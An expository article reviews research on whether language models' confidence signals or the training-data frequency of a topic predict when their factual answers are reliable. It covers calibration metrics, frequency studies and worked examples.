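# Whether a language model's confidence, or how often a topic appears in its training data, shows when its answer is reliable

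## What a model's probabilities measure, and how a reliability signal is judged

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about everything from the capital of France to the by-laws of a small town. Many of the answers are right, but others are hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements written in the same fluent prose. Readers who can't tell the two apart by their wording need another sign of which answers to trust and which to check. Researchers have looked for one in the training data, by estimating how much text it contains about the subject, and in the model itself, by measuring how confident it is.

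### How a model comes to answer questions

Training starts with a corpus, a very large collection of text. Much of it is web pages, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, and developers add books, computer code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model reads a stretch of tokens and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

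The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the next word is "participants", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the model had given that word 50%, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

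The product is a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as an estimate of a probability distribution over text, and they write the quantity that training minimises, the cross-entropy loss, as

Loss = average of −log p(x), over texts x from the training distribution

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the text. Truth does not appear in this formula. A false sentence in the corpus pulls the probabilities towards itself just as a true one does. Base models nevertheless pick up a great deal of fact, because good prediction demands it: as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model can only continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 accurately if it has learned how to multiply.

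To produce an answer, a program runs the model on the question, uses the probabilities to pick one token, and appends that token to the text. It then runs the model on the longer text and repeats these steps until the model outputs a special token that marks the end. The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares each number and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. How often an answer appears therefore depends partly on the chosen temperature.

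A base model continues text, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question instead of an answer. Developers can make a helpful reply the most likely continuation by formatting the input as a dialogue, but they also change the model itself through post-training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example responses. In preference tuning, a learned model of human preferences scores its responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as an exact-match check does the scoring.

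Post-training changes what a model's probabilities represent. In their position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) note that pretraining pushes the model to match a whole distribution, whereas a reward is given to one response at a time. A model earns the most reward by putting all the probability on the best-scoring response, although developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the pretrained model. In a version of their example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that reproduces faithful reports of past tosses gives "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model trained with rewards for correct guesses should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Both models do what they were trained to do, but only the first model's probability matches the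 coin's chance of landing heads.

### Text probability, truth and training frequency

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the probability that the model produces a particular string of text, the probability that the answer is true, and the number of times a fact, name or topic occurs in the training corpus (its training frequency).

The model's arithmetic yields the probability of a string directly. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y1, y2 and so on up to yT, it is the product of the token probabilities:

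p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × … × p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

A model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The probability of the string "Paris" therefore understates the probability the model gives to that answer, which is 0.9 across the two wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, "computer" and "PC" compete for the same limited probability even where either would do.

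Length makes the problem worse. Seven tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.48, so a full sentence scores below a one-word reply with the same content. Some researchers correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p(y | x)^(1/T) for T tokens, which brings the seven-token sentence back to 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues say the correction has little theoretical justification; it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes roughly true.

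A more direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings s that share a meaning c:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s with meaning c

The sum for Paris is 0.9. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers sample answers from the model and group them by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call the probability of the most likely meaning the model's semantic confidence. The method suits short factual answers, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) warn in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the possible paraphrases of a complicated claim are too many and too hard to delimit.

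Adding up the probabilities of different wordings accounts for answers that mean the same thing, but the total doesn't show whether the answer is right. If the model had put 0.9 on "London" and "It's London" together, the sum would be the same and the answer would be wrong. The sum measures the share of the model's output that carries a given meaning. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish this share from credence, the degree of belief that a rational agent would hold in the answer. They observe that people who treat the two as equal are making an assumption, usually without stating it. Even a credence can be badly mistaken about the world. Wagner and Abend give the example of a model that mirrors public opinion and so asserts in about one reply in ten that the Earth is flat. That rate would be a fair estimate of how many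 people believe the claim, but far too high as the probability that it is true.

Training frequency is a property of the corpus, so one could count it without running a model. Kalai and colleagues remark that Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. The frequency of a subject can differ hugely from the frequency of a fact about it. For example, a town's name may occur a million times in a corpus that contains nothing about who designed its bus station. Researchers therefore often count co-occurrence, the appearance of a question's subject and its answer in the same passage. Barolo notes that most companies keep the detailed make-up of their corpora private, and that even developers who release a model's parameters often withhold its data. Projects that publish everything, such as the OLMo models and their corpus Dolma, are rare.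 When the corpus is closed, researchers have to estimate the count from a proxy such as Wikipedia page views.

### Calibration and discrimination

An individual answer is right or wrong, so a confidence of 80% in it cannot be checked alone. It can be checked across many answers. A signal is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Kalai and colleagues use the classic comparison with a weather forecaster. On days when the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain about 80% of the time. If it rains less often, the forecaster is overconfident.

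Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is separate from calibration, and often more useful to somebody deciding which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) sets out the standard measures of both, all of which need only a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer.

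Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, over all groups b

Here n(b) is the number of answers in group b, acc(b) is the fraction of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

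The Brier score drops the groups and takes the mean squared error over single answers:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))², over all answers i

where p(i) is the confidence in answer i and y(i) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which makes it harder to game than ECE and harder to interpret.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and wager that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the wager wins, with ties counting half:

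AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the right answer and s⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. All the answers fall into one confidence group, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each right answer has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one has a squared error of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score, which is the average, is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

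If the same model attaches 70% to every answer and still gets 70 right, the gap disappears and the ECE is 0. The Brier score improves to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The model now meets the definition of perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. Matta and colleagues use the same construction to argue that calibration cannot be the only test of a confidence signal.

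The signal must vary between answers to help a user choose among them. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90% to 60 of the answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. It still has 70 right answers and an ECE of 0, but a user who checks the 40 doubtful answers now finds 24 of the 30 errors, compared with an average of 12 from checking 40 at random. The last case in the table has the same ranking of answers but inflated probabilities.

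| Confidence in 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 95% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The numbers in the bottom row are poor as probabilities, since the answers at 80% are right only 40% of the time. But they are exactly as useful for deciding which answers to check as the numbers in the row above. Their Brier score is still slightly worse than that of the constant 70%, which gives no help in choosing what to check. A user who needs to know the risk in one answer needs calibrated numbers, while an editor with time to check 40 answers out of 100 needs a good ranking.

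ECE has two further weaknesses. It depends on how the answers are grouped, because overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others within a wide group. It also depends on the questions as much as on the model. Suppose the 100 answers at a constant 70% consist of 50 on famous subjects, with 45 right, and 50 on obscure ones, with 25 right. The ECE over the whole set is 0, but the model is underconfident by 20 points on the famous half and overconfident by 20 points on the obscure half. A low ECE on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence will be accurate for a user who asks only about obscure subjects.

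### The candidate signals

Four of the five main signals of reliability that researchers have proposed come from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that token probability is the only one of these four that exists without further effort. Using it still requires access to the model's numerical output and a decision about which tokens make up the answer. Stated confidence is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, so anyone who can chat with the model can obtain it. Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires asking the same question several times. If 12 of 16 replies share a meaning, that meaning scores 0.75. Internal states are the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. To use them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers and predicts whether the answer is right.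 This requires access to the inside of the model and answers already marked right or wrong.

Training frequency, the fifth signal, comes from the corpus and is available before the model answers. It is a count, not a probability, so ECE and the Brier score apply only after someone has measured how often answers at each frequency are correct. AUROC applies directly because a count can rank answers as well as a percentage can.

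## How training frequency affects what a model can recall

On average, language models do better on subjects that their training data covers more. Without this pattern, training frequency couldn't warn a user that an answer may be unreliable. Researchers have found it in trivia questions, arithmetic, scholarly references and facts in a dozen languages, and one team produced it experimentally by deleting training documents. But frequency predicts a model's average accuracy on a group of facts much better than it predicts whether the model will get one fact right, and the strength of the effect depends on the model's size.

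### The first studies

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how well a corpus supports an answer by counting the documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A plain word search would also pick up people called Florence, so they used entity linking, in which software uses context to label each mention with the identifier of a specific person, place or thing.

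Accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The questions with few relevant documents were not harder in themselves, since human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest. The document counts are rough, however. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

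The same team then tested whether the relevant documents cause the higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus. Next, they sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, while both models did badly on questions that had lost only a few. The experiment shows that the documents matter, but it doesn't show how much accuracy each extra document adds, because it removed all of them at once.

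A month later, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, looked for a way to predict correctness from the question alone. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from the fact database Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which are easy to look up. Across ten models, the correlation between correctness and the logarithm of page views ranged from about 0.1 in a small model to about 0.4 in the strongest version of GPT-3 they tested. Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Models did well on questions about a subject's country regardless of page views, probably because names often suggest the country.

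Mallen and colleagues also found that increasing model size improved answers mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. By contrast, Kandpal and colleagues had seen clear gains from size on rare questions. Mallen and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the older question sets favour popular subjects.

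Frequency also affects arithmetic, even though a model could in principle apply a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% right overall. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training data than when it was among the least common tenth. It did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23, although even the rarer numbers occur millions of times. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, because small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply. The gap almost vanished when the task was to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. This suggests that frequency matters less once a model has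 learned a general rule.

### Which count predicts recall best

The early studies counted different things, and comparing their counts fairly requires a corpus in which every mention of every subject is known. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built one from English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on it, the largest with 1 billion parameters. To identify mentions, they combined Wikipedia's links with entity linking and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" means his team in one sentence and a city in another. A search for "Buffalo" would count both and miss sentences that call the team only "the Bills".

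String searches return a smaller share of relevant passages as they return more matches. Even in long lists of results, over 97% of the passages the LMEnt index returned were relevant. That share fell to 84% for string searches on an entity's exact standard name, and to 27% for those that ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

With reliable counts, the researchers compared five predictors of their largest model's accuracy on PopQA: page views for the subject, page views for the answer, passages that mention the subject, passages that mention the answer, and passages that mention both. The number of passages that mention both tracked accuracy best, and the same held for models trained on broader corpora. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that, among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the counts for the subject alone and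 the answer alone no longer correlated with accuracy. Those counts had correlated with accuracy in the full set only because common names tend to co-occur with many others.

| Proxy | What it counts | What a user needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | The subject's name | Measures readers' interest, not the amount of text |
| String or n-gram count | Passages with an exact run of words | A searchable corpus | Misses other names and mixes up things that share one |
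| Entity or document count | Passages or documents that mention the subject under any name | An annotated corpus | Ignores which fact the question asks for |
| Co-occurrence | Passages or documents that mention both subject and answer | An annotated corpus and the answer | The text may not state the fact |

The best predictor is how often the right answer appears with the subject in the training data, but it is also the hardest to use, because someone who needs to ask the question doesn't know the right answer. They can count how often the model's answer appears with the subject instead, but a high count shows only that the two names often appear together. Lack of access to the training data is a smaller obstacle. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same questions in five open corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, which suggests that a count from an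 open English corpus is a reasonable stand-in for a count from a closed one.

Even a good co-occurrence count treats all pairs alike. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, point out that some names appear in so many contexts that a shared passage says little about their relationship. Their corpus contained 398 passages that mention the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC, and 172 of those also mention Budapest, its home. The model they tested completed that fact correctly 66% of the time. Ohio and Columbus met in 1.2 million passages, but these were only a tenth of the passages that mention Ohio, and accuracy on Ohio's capital was 19%. To account for this, they compare the co-occurrence of a subject s and an answer o with what chance would produce:

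I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log2 [ P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

Here P(s) is the share of passages that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer, and P(s, o) the share that mention both. They take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the result MI, for mutual information. A last step brings in the number of parameters Φ to give size-dependent mutual information:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log2 Φ)

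Jiang and colleagues tested these measures on 24 models and 12,671 facts, with 20 wordings of each type of question. They grouped facts with similar scores and computed R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a measure explains. For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, R² was 0.60 for plain co-occurrence, 0.85 for MI and 0.86 for SMI. The size term in SMI makes little difference, since a fact with an MI of 0.5 gets an SMI of 0.489 in a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.491 in one with 100 billion.

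The correction for chance is also only partial, because the formula multiplies by P(s, o) and so still ranks the pair Ohio and Columbus far above Csepel SC and Budapest. The high R² values describe averages over groups. For single facts, the mean squared error for Pythia-12B fell from 0.087 with co-occurrence to 0.075 with SMI, so the typical error in predicted accuracy was still about 27 percentage points.

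In the open model OLMo-7B, frequency also predicts recall better for groups of facts than for single facts. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the frequency of a group of facts and the chance of recalling them. A frequency cut-off correctly predicted whether the model would recall a single fact 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the language. In English it was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

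Models recalled some facts that were rare in languages such as Catalan because the English version was common, especially where the languages share an alphabet and so spell names alike. How the text mentions a fact may also matter. The LMEnt models were more likely to recall frequent facts correctly if the corpus had named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions. During training, those models also learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times.

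### What frequency changes inside the model

Frequency also leaves a trace in the model's internal states. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model goes through dozens of layers of computation to arrive at "trumpet". For some relations, one simple formula approximates all of it:

o ≈ W s + b

where s is the list of numbers that represents the subject at a middle layer, o is the list from which the model produces its answer, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that stay the same for every musician. Researchers say that the model represents such a relation linearly. They test it by using the formula to edit the subject's numbers and checking whether the model's answer changes as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

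Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured this for 25 relations in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. The success rate of the edits correlated more strongly with the average co-occurrence of subjects and answers (0.82) than with the frequency of subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59). Regardless of the stage of training, edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average co-occurrence in a relation passed a threshold. The threshold was about 1,100 co-occurrences in GPT-J, 2,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,400 in the smaller OLMo-1B. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with larger models needing less repetition.

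A model does not need a linear representation to answer correctly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time. Yet stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data, and edits that assumed a linear representation worked only 44% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from the model how often an answer term occurs in the corpus. With the linear measurements, their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. When they used only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer, their estimates were barely better than guessing the average frequency. Token probability is therefore not just a proxy for frequency, and a user may learn something from each.

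Frequent associations are also harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave their 1-billion-parameter model a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked it to complete the same sentence. It repeated the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in its training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) extends the comparison to 31 models. Models were generally more likely to give the memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt when they were larger or the subject was more frequent, although the effect of frequency varied between models.

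### A law that combines size and frequency

Most of these studies vary only the fact, but *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) also varied the model. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references they received. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with published records, and another model judged its relevance to the topic. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other researchers tested it against human reviewers, who found no fabricated references among those it had accepted.

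The researchers fitted a curve to the 16 dense models in the set, which are models that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P has to be in billions, because with a raw count the formula would give even the smallest model a quality above 0.99 on every topic.

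For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1,000 works, log10 P is 0.90 and log10 S is 3. The sum in the brackets is 1.34 + 1.38 − 5.19 = −2.47, and σ(−2.47) is 0.08. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Model size | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The large model does better on the obscure topic than the small model does on the popular one. In the fitted law, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality as much as a 1,600-fold increase in works on the topic. To reach a quality of 0.5, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 800 works on the topic, and one with 70 billion needs about 220,000. A model with 8 billion would need about 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has.

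The formula's shape comes from an idea about how networks store facts. A network has many more facts to store than it has independent directions in its internal space, so it uses directions that overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, the others interfere. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so four times as many dimensions mean half the interference. Repetition in the corpus, meanwhile, strengthens the stored signal. If a fact's frequency is f and its signal grows as f^b for some exponent b, then

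signal / noise ≈ f^b / (1/√N) = f^b × √N

and the logarithm of this ratio is b log f + ½ log N. If f grows as a power of S, and N as a power of P, the result is a weighted sum of log S and log P, which is what stands inside the sigmoid. Smith and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the formula. They cannot test its assumptions one by one, and other curves might fit the data as well.

The curve has three parts. At the bottom, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable, and eight of its nine references on political science were the same book with different years. In the middle, quality rises roughly with the logarithms of model size and topic frequency, and models often name a real paper but get the year, the venue or a co-author wrong. Near the top, nearly all references are right and further gains are small. As quality rises, models also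 recall less famous work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The law leaves 40% of the variance in quality unexplained (R² = 0.60). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Training must account for part of the rest, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 while Qwen3 8B, without its reasoning mode, averaged 0.05. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody varied a topic's frequency while holding everything else fixed, and newer models may have both more parameters and better data. S reflects the number of possible correct answers as well as repetition. A topic with a million works offers far more correct answers than one with 32, and the prompt let each model pick the ten references it recalled best, so some of the apparent benefit of frequency may come from having more to choose from.

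### Why the effect weakens as models grow

A sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so the fitted law implies that frequency matters most for models of medium quality. Ten times as many works on a topic add about 0.12 to a quality score of 0.5, but only about 0.02 to a score of 0.05 or 0.95. As models grow, the frequency effect therefore strengthens at first and later weakens.

This helps to explain why older studies seem to contradict newer ones. The models that Mallen and colleagues tested in 2022 were improving from very low accuracy, and the larger ones had learned popular facts first, which made the correlation with page views stronger. Among the even smaller LMEnt models, extra size improved accuracy on frequent facts but barely changed it on rare ones. In contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and an average quality of 0.85, showed almost no correlation between quality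 and the number of works on a topic (0.02, against a median of 0.55 over the 38 models). A ceiling effect may not fully explain this, because Grok 3 showed no correlation either (−0.04) at an average quality of only 0.69.

A complementary explanation is storage capacity. Earlier research estimates that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a larger model has room for facts that appear less often in its training data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and found that accuracy on each tier follows its own S-shaped curve as models grow. In open models, ten times as many parameters added 7 percentage points on the easiest tier, where most models already did well, 30 points on the fourth, and only 2 points on the hardest, where even the strongest models in the study scored 22% to 28%. Li assigned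 questions to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, so the results show the order in which models acquire facts as they grow, but they don't independently test the effect of frequency.

The largest models still have difficulty with rare facts, often because they fail to retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer direct questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there).

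In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. But of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. When the model reasoned before answering, recall rose by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap to about 12. Page views are therefore a weaker guide to the reliability of a large model's answers when it reasons first than when it answers immediately.

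These facts still come from Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues describe them as relatively prominent, so the results may not carry over to a private person's birthday or a village by-law. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the wider literature in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that scaling has raised average performance, but failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, although the overall correlation between its scores and topic frequency was negligible. Smith and colleagues estimate from their law that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, which is still 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

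## Why frequent topics and strong associations still give wrong answers

Training frequency predicts how often a model is right about a group of subjects, but a user usually has to judge a single answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on frequent topics and 50 of 100 right on rare topics, a large gap of 20 percentage points. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one is on a frequent topic and the wrong one on a rare topic 36% of the time, and both are on equally frequent topics 48% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for topic frequency is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

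A user who checks every rare-topic answer finds 50 of the 80 errors, compared with an average of 40 from checking 100 answers at random. The other 30 errors are on frequent topics, so topic frequency doesn't help the user find them. Some occur because the training data strongly associates the subject with a wrong answer.

### Counting the words in questions and answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts of how often text appears in a model's training corpus can flag individual wrong answers (*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*). They used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because its training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They indexed the corpus so they could look up how often any sequence of tokens occurs. For each question, they looked up n-grams (sequences of n consecutive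 tokens) of one to five tokens. For each answer, they looked up single tokens, pairs and the whole text.

They turned these counts into two kinds of score. One was the plain average of the counts. The other measured how predictable the wording is:

score = average of log [ count(n-gram) / count(its first n − 1 tokens) ]

If "the Communist" occurs 100 times and "the Communist Manifesto" 40 times, the ratio for the longer phrase is 0.4 (treating each word as one token). The score is high when each token often follows the ones before it.

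The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which the model answers from memory, and CoQA, which it answers from a passage in the prompt. In the main test, an answer counted as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

The frequency of the question's wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but showed no relation to correctness on CoQA. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness better than the frequency counts on all three datasets.

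One of the researchers' examples suggests why the counts are weak. It asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. "Manifesto", which the model splits into three tokens, occurs about 1.6 million times in the corpus, and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times. The common n-gram dominates the average, and neither count measures how often the corpus names Marx and Engels as the authors. Longer n-grams are more specific, but many never occur in the corpus, including 44% of the five-token runs in the NQ-Open questions.

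Counts of the answer's wording had a less simple relation to correctness, which makes sense because a string such as "New York" has the same high count whatever the question. Very frequent answers were often false, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorised or formulaic phrases. Below a certain frequency, answers were more often the names of real people, places or things, and answers with higher counts were more likely to be correct. On CoQA, by contrast, frequent answers were much more likely to be right. This relation weakened when the researchers accepted partial matches, so it may arise partly because short, common phrases are easier to match exactly.

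To test whether counts add anything to token probability, the researchers trained small classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct half the time. The simplest classifier applied a single cut-off to the answer's log-probability. Others were decision trees, which sort answers through a series of yes-or-no tests. The table shows the percentage of answers each classifier labelled correctly for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation over five runs. The trees in the table use at most three tests per answer.

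| Question set | Cut-off on answer probability | Tree with answer probability | Tree with raw counts added | Tree with n-gram scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2 ± 1.8 | 77.3 ± 2.6 | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 77.2 ± 2.5 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2 ± 12.6 | 58.8 ± 7.6 | 72.7 ± 5.7 | 55.2 ± 14.1 |
| CoQA | 69.7 ± 1.2 | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |

Raw counts improved the decision tree by one or two points on TriviaQA and CoQA and by 14 points on NQ-Open, but the larger gain is not robust. It is only about 8 points over the simple cut-off, whose own results varied by more than 8 points between runs. A small neural network gained only 4 points from the same counts, and n-gram scores made the tree worse. The combined classifiers also used the question's log-probability, which requires no corpus, so the counts may not account for all of the gain.

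Some of the NQ-Open errors detected using the counts were also easy for a user to spot without searching 1.3 trillion tokens. The prompt contained worked examples marked "Q:" and "A:", and the model sometimes wrote "Q:" where its answer should have been. These replies all have the same n-gram score, so a decision tree can isolate them. One tree put 57 wrong replies, including these, in a single branch.

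### Measuring how much similar text surrounds a question

Exact counts miss text that says the same thing in other words. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used a measure that allows for paraphrase. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The density of the training data around a question q is then

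density(q) = (1/n) × Σ K(x, q), over all n passages x in the corpus

where K is a function that is largest when x is close to q and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

The researchers first raised the density on purpose by mixing copies or paraphrases of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, into about 100,000 training questions. Llama 2 7B did better on those questions after training on this mixture, and density predicted the improvement. One exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9.

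Natural differences in density had much smaller effects. In a second experiment, the researchers split the Pile, a large public corpus, into 3.5 billion short segments and tested Pythia 6.9B, a model trained on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict. On MMLU, the density of the nearest passages had no reliable effect on the perplexity of the questions and only a slight effect on that of the correct answers. On a second question set, the slight effect was on the questions, and there was no reliable effect on the correct answers. When the researchers estimated density from a random sample of the corpus instead, higher density went with slightly higher perplexity, rather than lower, for text from the corpus itself.

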